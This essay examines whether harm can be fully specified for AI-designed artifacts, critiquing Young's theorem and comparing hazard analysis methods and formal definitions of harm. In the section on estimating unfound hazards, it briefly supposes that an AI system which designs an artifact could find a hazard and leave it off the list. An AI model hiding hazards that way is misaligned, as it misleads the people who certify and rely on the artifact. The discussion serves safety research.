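Even if we had a word for everything and a rule for every circumstance, people would still have to agree on what the rules should forbid. Smith describes a chain of intentions that starts with a public that wants peace. The president takes this to require a strong defence, the defence department takes that to require nuclear weapons, and at the end of the chain a technician writes a program to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. If a correct program is one that does what somebody intended, then whether this program is correct depends on whose intention counts.

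Medicine has the same trouble with its rule to do no harm. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, asks whether chemotherapy harms a patient if it lengthens life but makes it worse. Young also describes an AI system that must "minimize harm" and can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Perfect predictions wouldn't settle the choice, because people disagree about how to compare the outcomes.

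Young measures such disagreement with what the paper calls semantic entropy. Let P(m) be the probability that someone uses a word with meaning m. The semantic entropy of the word is

H(S) = −Σ P(m) log P(m)

where the sum runs over the possible meanings. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If everyone means the same thing by "harm", the entropy is 0. If half of them count emotional distress as harm and half don't, it is 1 bit.

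A cautious author can sometimes avoid the disagreement by forbidding anything that anyone considers a harm. This works for lead in toys, which nobody needs. In the triage case it would forbid both choices, because some people think the first does more harm and others think the second does. The user of an AI-designed artifact can also reject the design. This is often acceptable, but rejecting a drug leaves the patients ill, which some people would also call a harm.

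### Young's theorem

Young also claims to prove that a complete specification of harm is impossible, working through four levels of specification to reach the theorem. The first and simplest is a list that labels each state of the world harmful or harmless. Young objects that nobody can check such a list without already knowing what harm is, and that the same treatment can be harmful in one setting and beneficial in another. The second is a prediction of which states will turn out to be harmful. Checking it requires the list again, and some harms come to light years later.

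At the third level, a formal system has a domain of states, a set of classes such as "safe" and "harmful", and rules that assign states to classes. A robot may obey every rule and still cause psychological harm that its builders left out of the system. Young adds that proving the rules complete would require solving the halting problem, which means determining for any program whether it will ever finish, and no program can do that. This is less of an obstacle for certified designs, because the supplier can limit itself to designs for which it has found a proof.

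The fourth level ignores what the rules are about and measures how much information they carry. Let O be the truth about whether a design is harmful. Its entropy H(O) measures how uncertain someone is about O before consulting the specification, and I(O;I), the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the specification I removes. Young's theorem is that for any specification whose ground truth is external to it,

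I(O;I) < H(O)

In a proof sketch, Young argues that O contains information the specification lacks, because O is external to it. If the specification captured harm perfectly, I(O;I) would equal H(O), and the specification would fully determine O. This contradicts the first claim, so Young concludes that I(O;I) must be strictly less than H(O).

A small example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose an AI proposes four alloys, all equally likely, two of which contain lead, and exactly those two are harmful. The uncertainty about whether a given alloy is harmful is 1 bit. The specification is the rule "an alloy is harmful if and only if it contains lead". In general,

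I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I)

where H(O|I) is the uncertainty that remains after someone applies the specification. Here nothing remains, so I(O;I) is also 1 bit and the two sides are equal. The harm happens in people's bodies and the rule is on paper, so the truth is as external as anyone could ask, but the rule still captures all of it.

The argument's first step is mistaken because it assumes the conclusion. Something outside a specification may contain information that the specification lacks, but the step assumes that it always does. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about its territory. But a map can still completely answer a single question, such as whether a road connects two towns.

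Later that year, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) restricted the theorem to concepts that are ambiguous or depend on context, expressed this as the condition H(O) > 0, and derived the result from the data processing inequality. Under that inequality, processing information can't add to what it reveals about its source, so the inequality shows only that I(O;I) is no greater than H(O). The new condition doesn't exclude the alloys either, because H(O) is above 0 whenever some designs are harmful and others aren't, even if everyone agrees which are which. This is also a problem for Young's suggestion that researchers could estimate H(O) from how much people disagree about harm.

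A narrower result holds. The inequality is strict exactly when the specification leaves some doubt about harm, and a small change to the alloy example produces that doubt. Suppose manufacturers are equally likely to use each alloy for toys or for shielding in an X-ray room, and lead is harmful only in toys. Two of the eight equally likely cases are now harmful, and H(O) is about 0.81 bits. Knowing only whether an alloy contains lead leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so the specification captures about 0.31 bits. No rule about composition can do better, because a lead alloy is harmful in toys and harmless in shielding. The example quantifies the vocabulary argument. The gap closes if the specification adds a term for how people will use the alloy.

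The theorem therefore doesn't show that every specification of harm must be incomplete. Where people disagree, there is also no single O for a specification to capture, so someone has to choose whose judgement to write down. That is a serious problem, but information theory doesn't show that it is insoluble. Young acknowledges that the proof rests on assumptions about formal systems and external reference that others could challenge.

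### Incomplete specifications that are still safe

A complete specification accepts all harmless designs and no others. Safety requires only that every accepted design be harmless, even if the specification also rejects many harmless ones. In the example with toys and shielding, a ban on lead rejects a good X-ray shield, but it accepts no harmful alloy.

Young proposes the safety-capability ratio, I(O;I)/H(O), as a measure of how well aligned a system is, with lower values meaning more danger. The ban on lead scores 0.38, although it rejects everything harmful. With the original four alloys, a rule that accepts only the two containing lead scores a perfect 1, because anyone who knows its verdicts can work out which alloys are harmful. The ratio measures how well the verdicts predict harm, even if the rule accepts what is harmful and rejects what is safe, and a specification can be safe without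 its verdicts predicting harm well.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a gap in a specification matters only if it makes an unacceptable option rank highest. If a specification scores every available plan within ε of its true value, the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best available plan. For example, if scores are accurate to within 3 points and the best plan is truly worth 90, that plan scores at least 87. The highest-scoring plan must also score at least 87, so it is worth at least 84.

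The bound is valid, but it has to hold for every plan the designer might choose, including plans nobody has examined. The paper notes that the result doesn't establish safety if the standard of true value omits a critical constraint. An unforeseen harm can be missing from both the score and the standard, and then both give a disastrous plan nearly the same value.

Conservative rules have a similar weakness. The ban on lead was safe in the example because the example assumed that lead was the only hazard, but a real lead-free alloy might contain cadmium. A rule that rejects every design accepts nothing harmful, but it is useless. To know that a rule which accepts some designs accepts only harmless ones, someone must have grounds for thinking that those designs cause no harm of any kind, including kinds nobody has named.

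This suggests a stronger claim than that lists of harms are incomplete: in an open world, any rule loose enough to accept something useful will also accept something harmful. Nobody has proved this, and it is probably false for some artifacts, such as a program that sorts a list of names on a computer with no network connection. It is much harder to dismiss for a drug, or for software on millions of connected machines.

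Young's later paper moves from describing harm to proposing hardware that limits an AI system's speed, force and reach, whatever its software does. It models these limits on a circuit breaker, which responds only to current. Such a conservative rule needs no theory of harm, because a robot arm that can't push hard won't crush anyone, whatever made it move. But a limit protects only against harms that depend on the quantity it restricts. A poisonous molecule can do harm without force, and a cap on each computer's downloads might not protect the hospitals' network from millions of computers that all stay under it.

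## The case for finding harms by systematic hazard analysis

Safety engineers approve chemical plants and aircraft without a complete list of the harms these could cause. They argue that an incomplete list can be good enough if people search for hazards systematically and keep revising the list as they learn more. A search that finds nine hazards out of ten still lets the designer prevent those nine. For a certified artifact, each hazard found can become a clause in the specification, which the proof must then cover.

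Engineers call the search hazard analysis. The method supplies a set of questions to ask about every part or function of the artifact, including those people would otherwise skip. If simply asked about the dangers of a refrigerator, most people would name a few and stop. Hazard analysis is a good way to catch harms that people would have forgotten, but it is harder to establish whether it also finds harms that nobody had conceived of.

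### Three older methods

Ladkin's *Ontological Analysis* (2005) traces the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to the chemical company ICI in 1963. A team divides a design into sections, states what each section is supposed to do, and combines guide words with physical quantities to generate possible departures from that intention. For a pipe, "no" and "flow" give "no flow", and "more" and "pressure" give "too much pressure". Teikari's *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (2014) lists seven guide words and six quantities, which give 42 combinations for each section. The team sets aside the meaningless combinations and asks what would follow from each of the others. If an accident could follow, the team looks for possible causes, checks what protection exists, and recommends more if that isn't enough.

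Software has no pressure or flow, so software versions of HAZOP use phrases such as "function continues to execute after termination conditions are satisfied". For the disk-cleaning program, an engineer would ask what happens if it keeps deleting after 20 GB is free. On a Korean project to build a reactor protection system, engineers asked 20 such questions about each of 19 program modules. One finding, according to Teikari, was that a module handled impossible sensor readings only after finishing its other logic. This didn't affect safety, but the team suggested handling them earlier.

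Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from the components. The team lists the ways each one can fail, such as a valve sticking open or shut, and traces the effect on the whole system. It then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it in time, so that the worst failures get attention first.

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to its causes. In Teikari's example, two pumps supply a tank, and either can deliver enough water alone. Each pump has four possible faults. The tank runs short only if both pumps fail, which takes one fault in each, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways for it to happen. If the faults are independent and each has a probability of 1 percent, a given pump fails with a probability of about 3.9 percent, and both fail with a probability of about 0.16 percent. (Teikari's own figure, 0.148, is nearly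 a hundred times too high.)

The tree contains only the causes that somebody put in it. Suppose the engineers overlooked that the pumps share a power supply, which also fails with a probability of 1 percent. The probability that the tank runs short is then about 1.2 percent, more than seven times the first estimate, which covered only the sixteen combinations they had worked out.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

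Leveson, an engineer who devised a rival to these methods, set out the case against them in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and assume that accidents happen because a component fails, though she credits HAZOP with looking at other deviations as well. Software seldom fails in that sense. It usually causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a setting where that is unsafe.

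Her main example is a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene and the catalyst reacted and produced gas. An automatic device closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. All the protective equipment worked as designed until the reactor burst.

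Leveson's objection is especially strong for an artifact with a certificate. The certificate shows that the program does what its specification requires, so an FMEA of the program would list almost nothing. FMEA remains useful for the hardware, which can still fail. But the program that deletes the photographs is working correctly when it deletes them, so no failure mode of the program leads to their loss.

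Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. In this view, accidents happen when the person or system controlling a process fails to keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken.

### STPA applied to the disk cleaner

STPA has four steps. In the first, the people with a stake in the system name the losses they refuse to accept. The owner of the computer would name the loss of files and the loss of a working machine. If somebody also asks the people who share the owner's network, they would add the loss of their connection. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. For the disk cleaner, these could be:

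- H-1: a file that has no other copy is open to deletion.
- H-2: the disk is too full to save new work.
- H-3: a very large number of computers demand data at the same moment.

The second step is a diagram of the control structure, which records who controls what and what information comes back. The owner starts the cleaning program and sees how much space is free. The program orders the file system to delete folders and receives a list of folders and their sizes. The program's publisher is above them both, and sends every copy its schedule and receives crash reports. The diagram shows two gaps. The program gets no information about whether a file has another copy, and the publisher sets a time for millions of machines without information about the load on the network.

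In the third step, the analysts ask whether each control action in the diagram could be unsafe in any of four ways. For the action "delete a folder", the answers might be as follows.

| Way of being unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take the action | The program leaves the cache alone and the disk fills up | H-2 |
| The controller takes the action | The program deletes the only copy of the photographs | H-1 |
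| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The program deletes a folder before its backup has finished | H-1 |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The program continues after 20 GB is free | H-1 |

The publisher's action "set the cleaning time" needs the same analysis. Setting the time is unsafe if every copy gets the same hour, which leads to H-3.

In the fourth step, analysts look for causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Every controller acts on a process model, its representation of what it controls. The cleaning program's model treats any file the system doesn't need to start as a file nobody needs. Analysts also ask how a correct action could fail to have its intended effect. For example, the program deletes 20 GB of cached copies, but the operating system keeps a hidden snapshot of deleted files. The free space doesn't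 increase, so the program looks for more to delete.

Each scenario suggests a requirement. The program must ask the owner before deleting a file that has no other copy, and each machine must choose its own cleaning time at random. The specification's author can add both as clauses, and the checker will then reject the original program. A proof of the second clause would show only that the machines choose random times, not that the network can handle the load.

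The photographs turn up easily in this analysis, as they would in a HAZOP or in a short conversation with the owner. The overloaded network turns up because the first step included other people's losses and the diagram included the publisher. An analyst who drew one owner and one computer could complete all four steps correctly and never come across it. STPA leaves both choices to the analyst. (It is also much easier to find the surge when you already know the story.)

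### How much the searches miss

The simplest test of a hazard search is whether it anticipates the accidents that later happen. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, cites experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP identified 71 percent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one of the cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Comparing a search with accident reports is also a generous test, because the reports contain only hazards that have already led to an accident.

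A study of 21 serious incidents investigated by the US Chemical Safety Board had a similar result. According to MacGregor's summary in *Results Matter*, the incidents killed 39 people between 1998 and 2008, and the most frequent contributing factor was that a hazard review had failed to identify a credible cause. However, the sample includes only accidents, so it omits cases where a review found a hazard and the plant's owners dealt with it before it caused one.

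Practitioners disagree about whether to blame the method or its users when a HAZOP misses a hazard. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute says a HAZOP finds nearly all major accident scenarios if the team has a competent leader, experts from the plant and up-to-date drawings, and also examines start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The firm says that when a HAZOP misses a scenario, it is usually because the client refused to consider those phases. That may well be true, and the reactor at Moerdijk did explode during start-up. But the claim is hard to test, because anyone can take a missed hazard as proof that one of the conditions wasn't met. MacGregor complains that people usually blame an inexperienced leader or a lack of management support, and rarely the method.

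Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tried to separate the effect of the method from the effect of its users. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Every group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each technique and two hours to apply it. On average, STPA produced 44.3% of the total safety requirements from the three techniques, FMEA 32.6% and fault trees 23.1%. STPA was also the slowest, taking an average of 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees.

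The researchers call these figures recall, which normally means the share of everything there is to find. But nobody knew how many requirements there were, so the total includes only what the students came up with. The three averages also add up to exactly 1, so either no two techniques ever led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total counts a requirement again for each technique that produced it. If the second explanation is right, the experiment shows that STPA produced almost twice as many requirements as fault trees, but not how many all three techniques missed. The results also come from just nine group reports by near-beginners.

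MacGregor compared HAZOP with process flow failure modes (PFFM), a method in which analysts follow the material through a plant and examine what happens if each component fails or an operator makes a mistake with it. Across three oil and gas facilities, HAZOP teams listed 822 possible causes of trouble, and PFFM listed 1,682. At the largest facility, a unit that turns heavy oil into lighter products and coke, PFFM found 1,024 causes that HAZOP had missed, and HAZOP found 95 that PFFM had missed.

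MacGregor promotes PFFM and heads an engineering firm. At two of the three facilities, PFFM consisted only of worksheets filled in from the drawings, with no team meeting. The HAZOP teams there found some hazards missing from the worksheets, such as forest fires and hail at a gas well, mostly because people who worked at the site knew about them. A count of causes also depends on how finely someone divides them, since one analyst may write "pump stops" where another lists five reasons for it to stop. Still, some of the HAZOPs' omissions were serious, such as a pool of burning liquid under the equipment at the largest facility.

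Most of the evidence in STPA's favour comes from people with a stake in it. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, judged her own analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system to be more complete than an existing high-quality fault tree. Her 2026 article calls a fertiliser-plant study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of STPA and HAZOP. An expert HAZOP team had made 436 recommendations before the plant opened but missed the need for a valve to close during a certain kind of shutdown, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the problem with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

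This is impressive, but HAZOP had already missed the cause of a fire at this plant, so STPA could not have done worse on that cause. A fair test would also include plants where STPA was used first and something later went wrong.

STPA was less useful when Koivisto (2025) applied it to a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland, in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. The plant's existing risk model covered 40 failure modes in 27 components, along with four kinds of operator error. STPA found all of them and described the operators' errors in more detail, but Koivisto concluded that it offered "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". The system was simple and had no automatic control, so it had few of the interactions that STPA is meant to find. Koivisto also considered only one loss, the melting of nuclear fuel in the storage pool.

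STPA misses problems too. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, describes how the computer scientist Daniel Jackson found problems that STPA had missed when he analysed an example from one of Leveson's books with Alloy, a tool for checking formal models. Jan Sanders of Ladkin's research group then applied the group's own method and found more that Jackson seemed to have missed. Ladkin thinks that if so many papers show a traditional method missing something, anyone who relies on that method is likely to miss something as well. He thinks people draw the wrong lesson from the usual retort that any doctoral student can improve a technique enough to win on a chosen example.

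### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

Biologists have a way to count fish in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, tag them and put them back, and later see how many of a second catch have tags. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, works for two teams that search independently for hazards. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

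N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and a second team finds 30, including 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If the second team also found 30 percent of the hazards that the first team missed, then its 30 hazards are 30 percent of the total, so the total is 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different hazards, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither team found.

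Caseley and colleagues had a rare chance to try this on a real project, because two companies competing for a British Ministry of Defence contract had both analysed the hazards of the same proposed equipment. Halfway through the competition, one company had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 67.5, of which the companies had together found 56. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 46.9, of which they had together found 46. Each company alone had found between 85 and 88 percent of that total. The hazards they missed were ordinary ones, such as excessive vibration, which only one company listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the other did.

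The estimated total fell by about 20, which is odd because further analysis doesn't in itself remove hazards. The designs may have changed, and different auditors did the matching each time. Matching takes judgement, because one company wrote "human error" where the other had three separate entries. The companies gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but two were rated negligible by one company and catastrophic by the other. Most of the differences in severity had a reason, such as one design using more toxic materials.

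The more serious problem is that the formula assumes every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose the true total in the earlier example is 200, made up of 40 obvious hazards and 160 obscure ones. The first team finds 60 percent of the obvious hazards and 10 percent of the obscure ones, which is 24 + 16 = 40. The second finds 45 percent and 7.5 percent, which is 18 + 12 = 30. On average, they have 10.8 obvious hazards and 1.2 obscure ones in common, a total of 12. These counts are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, but 142 hazards remain unseen instead of 42.

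Two teams with the same training make this error worse, because the same hazards are obvious to both. The two companies used the same safety standard, and both relied on HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. A large overlap between such teams' findings may mean that few hazards are left to find, or that both teams have the same blind spots. Teams with very different backgrounds can cause the opposite error. If a chemist and an electrician each find mainly the hazards of their own field, their findings overlap little and the estimate comes out too high.

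If there were a thousand more hazards that neither team could ever have found, all three counts would be the same, and so would the estimate. Capture-recapture can therefore show that a search was careless, but it can't count the harms that nobody can conceive of.

The same caution applies if AI systems do the searching. Koivisto suggests automating part of STPA so that software generates the questions for each step, and a language model could also propose answers. A second and third search would then take little effort. But two runs of one model have the same training, so a large overlap between their results would be weak evidence that they had found nearly everything. If the same AI system designs the artifact and looks for its hazards, it could also find a hazard and leave it off the list.

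### Have you thought of everything?

Ladkin asks two questions about completeness: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? He says analysts can't answer them with HAZOP or FMEA. A team stops when it has completed its worksheets, which shows that it followed the procedure but not that the procedure covers every hazard. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues likewise count the quality of human imagination among the main difficulties with both methods.

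In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* (2016), Ladkin argues that a list of hazards can be complete relative to the vocabulary used to describe a system. The analysts first list all the objects in the system, with their properties and the relations between them. A hazard is then anything harmful that they can express in this vocabulary, and with enough rigour they can list every such hazard and show that they have done so. Sanders used this method, which the group calls ontological hazard analysis.

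For the disk cleaner, the objects might be files, folders and programs, the properties might be size and contents, and the relations might be "is in", "is a copy of" and "needs". Going through these systematically would identify the hazards of deleting a file that has no copy and deleting a file that some program needs. It would miss the overloaded network, because the vocabulary doesn't include networks. The vocabulary argument from the previous section therefore also applies to Ladkin's method, but the method makes the limit visible. Ladkin recommends that analysts finish by asking which phenomena their criterion leaves out and trying to describe those as well. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, had similarly asked that analysts know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated.

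Safety engineers and those who think lists are hopeless agree that a list can be complete for a given vocabulary and that the vocabulary may leave something out, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. Safety engineers think repeated questioning will add the terms that matter for most artifacts. The studies support them for familiar types of hazard, such as a jammed valve or a missing alarm. The studies could not provide much evidence about unfamiliar types, because each one measured a search against hazards that another search or an accident had already revealed.

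### Unknown hazards on the road

ISO 21448, a car industry standard, explicitly accounts for hazards missing from the list. It covers harm from vehicle systems that work as their designers intended, such as a camera that mistakes the side of a white lorry for bright sky. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. If a scenario is known to be hazardous, the engineers change the design or restrict where the system may operate, and then test the result. They can't write a test for a scenario they don't know about, so the standard relies on activities that may reveal it, including randomised simulation, long drives on real roads and monitoring after the cars are on sale. A manufacturer has to show only that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not that no unknown hazards remain.

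Long drives can help show that harm is rare. If harmful events happen at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which is 5 percent when rn is about 3. A million hours without harm is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 3 per million hours. This applies even to kinds of harm that nobody has named, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the harm is.

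Finding harms by trial depends on the testers noticing them and on the trial resembling later use. A trial of the original disk cleaner on a thousand computers would soon have revealed the missing photographs. A trial of the corrected version might have revealed nothing, because a million computers fetching their files in the morning would overload the network but a thousand would not. Trials also miss harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts.

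The remaining protection is to keep revising the list once the artifact is in use. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes an analysis spread over several stages of a plant's design, construction and operation, so that it could account for changes. To catch unplanned changes, Leveson recommends identifying the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. At Moerdijk, such a check would have flagged the new catalyst. The change had also led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions had prevented an explosion. Revision works best for harms that give warnings like these. If a harm is disastrous the first time it occurs, people learn that it belongs on the list too late to prevent the disaster.

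## The case for a general definition of harm

A hazard analysis covers one artifact, so engineers have to start again for the next one. Some researchers would instead define harm once, in mathematical terms, and use that definition for every artifact. The specifications of a disk cleaner, a drug and a bridge could then all end with the same clause, that using the artifact harms nobody. This clause, called a harm predicate, would cover the loss of someone's photographs even if its writer never thought of photographs, because losing something you value is a harm whatever it is and however you lose it.

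Philosophers have long tried to define harm without much agreement. The philosopher Ben Bradley called the concept "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes him before offering its own definition, and a second group published a rival definition the same year. Both definitions compare what happened with a better alternative, but they disagree about what that alternative should be.

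### Comparing an action with a default action

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from what they consider the most widely accepted account of harm, that an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague when the agent could have done several other things, so they compare the action with a specified default, which for a drug might be a placebo.

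Let a be the action, ā the default action, x the circumstances and y the outcome, and let U measure how good the result is for the person affected. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum runs over the outcomes y′ that the default could have had, and P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that it would have had outcome y′, given what actually happened. In words: the harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, averaged over what might have happened, with cases where the default would have been no better counting as 0. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

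Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 patients out of 100 and doesn't affect the other 40, of whom 20 die. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. 80 patients recover with either treatment. The 20 who die after Treatment 1 would have died anyway, but half of the 20 killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered on their own. If recovery is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

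A theorem connects these figures with the average result. The expected utility of an action, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both treatments raise the chance of recovery by 0.3, Treatment 1 with a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and Treatment 2 with a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Recovery rates alone give no reason to choose between them. Richens and colleagues say that doctors nevertheless consistently prefer the first, and propose maximizing U − λh, where λ expresses how much the agent dislikes causing harm. Any λ above 0 makes Treatment 1 the better choice.

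The weak point is the claim that half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would otherwise have recovered. No trial can show this, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. The treatment's harm could be anywhere from 0, if it kills only people who would have died anyway, to 0.2, if it kills only people who would have recovered, and the recovery rates would be the same. A cautious certifier could assume the worst, but from recovery rates alone the worst case is 0.2 for Treatment 1 as well, so distinguishing the treatments requires knowing how each one works.

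### The same statistics with different harm

Giving a death after Treatment 2 a lower score than a death after Treatment 1 avoids all this for the disease as described, but not if the disease changes and the treatments exchange properties. Treatment 1 would then cure 80 patients and kill 20, while Treatment 2 would cure 60 and have no effect on the other 40. Treatment 1 would still score better, although it would now be the harmful one. Retraining would not fix this, because both recovery rates would still be 80 percent and the new data would look like the old.

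Richens and colleagues prove that for any factual objective, meaning one that scores only actions, circumstances and outcomes, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the objective favour a strictly harmful action. An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The proof assumes that the agent has a default action and at least two others, and that no action's worst outcome is as good as another's best. Maximizing U − λh, which is utility minus harm weighted by λ, never favours a strictly harmful action for any λ above 0.

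The theorem shows that such a change exists but doesn't show that it is likely. The favorable result for U − λh also assumes that the agent has the right causal model after the change, and the example of the exchanged treatments shows that the data may do little to identify that model.

One test of the method used aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. It used a model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms, and it measured harm against taking no drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Harm rose steeply near the top of the range, so giving up 0.2 percent of the effect removed half of the expected harm, and giving up 2 percent removed 90 percent.

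That apparently favorable trade-off was calculated in a model, and no patients changed their dose. The only outcome in the model is the severity of symptoms. "Harm" there means that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so a side effect such as restlessness isn't counted, however bad it is.

### Causing an outcome below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. They describe a situation with variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. One variable is the outcome, and each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1. The modeller also chooses a default utility d.

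The definition relies on a precise account of causation. Doing x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

- x and o both happened.
- There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if these had kept the values they actually had and the action had been x′, the outcome would have been o′.
- x contains nothing superfluous, so no part of it meets the first two conditions alone.

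The second condition deals with cases in which one cause produces an outcome before another can. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the heart attack implies that it did him no harm. But the cannonball did not in fact kill him, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death. By the same reasoning, a program that deletes someone's photographs an hour before the disk would have failed still causes their loss.

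Doing x then harms a person if

- H1: u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default; and
- H2: for some alternative x′ and some outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

It strictly harms the person if a further condition holds:

- H3: the outcome that x′ would really have had, with nothing held fixed, is at least as good as o.

H1 separates harming people from failing to help them. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so H2 holds. But if the default is having no clubs, Robin is no worse off than the default, so H1 fails and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default plausibly includes them, and Batman has harmed him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters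 count on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one.

Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, because it lets people who disagree about harm see that they disagree about a default. It's less of a strength in a specification, where someone has to settle the default before the proof begins. Suppose a disk cleaner detects that the disk is failing and gives no warning. We can use the definition to decide whether it harmed the owner or only failed to help, but only after someone has chosen the default d, which is the difficult part.

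### The treatments again

A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), defines the amount of harm as the gap between u(o) and either the default d or the better outcome u(o′), whichever is lower. It takes being cured as the default for the two treatments and calculates that Treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 percent. These figures differ from the earlier ones.

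Treatment 2 now harms all 20 patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed later, for the same reason that the heart attack harmed Batman. Of the 20 patients who die after Treatment 1, 16 (80 percent) would have survived with Treatment 2. No available choice would have helped the other four.

If nobody had invented Treatment 2, Treatment 1 would harm no one, because the only alternative would be no treatment, under which the same patients would die. Oddly, then, the harm a design does depends on which other designs the model includes.

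Beckers and colleagues object that, under the rival definition, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody if no treatment is the default. An agent that maximizes U − λh would usually still treat people, because it also counts recoveries. Treatment 2 is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment is worth 0.5, so the agent prefers Treatment 2 unless λ is above 3. In the drug calculation, λ was 100. The objection is more serious for a certificate that requires zero harm, because a sugar pill would pass and Treatment 2 would fail. Making a cure the default doesn't solve this, because both treatments and the sugar pill then do some harm, and nothing passes. A useful harm predicate needs a threshold or a trade-off, and neither definition supplies one.

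A default action has another weakness. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines, but whose patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the medicine. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has done no harm by definition. In the same way, a design that copies standard practice would count as harmless, however bad the practice was.

### Eight levels of safety specification

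Dalrymple, Halpern and colleagues rank safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. The table gives examples of these levels for the disk cleaner.

| Level | What serves as the specification | Disk-cleaning example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The owner just runs the program |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Reviewers try the program and say whether it seems safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A language model decides whether the program obeys "do nothing harmful" |
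| 3 | Hand-written formal clauses for limited properties | Every file outside the cache keeps its contents |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply some of the concepts | The program deletes no file that a network classes as a personal photograph |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people check | An AI drafts fifty clauses and engineers approve each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal clauses for comprehensive properties | The program harms nobody, under a written definition of harm |
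| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | The program does what everyone would want it to do |

A hand-written harm predicate belongs at level 6. If the definition is in logic but a neural network decides whether someone counts as injured, the predicate drops to level 4. The levels are ranked by how much safety each would give if someone implemented it successfully. That condition matters a great deal at level 6, because a general definition of harm with the wrong default protects the photographs less well than a correct rule about the cache.

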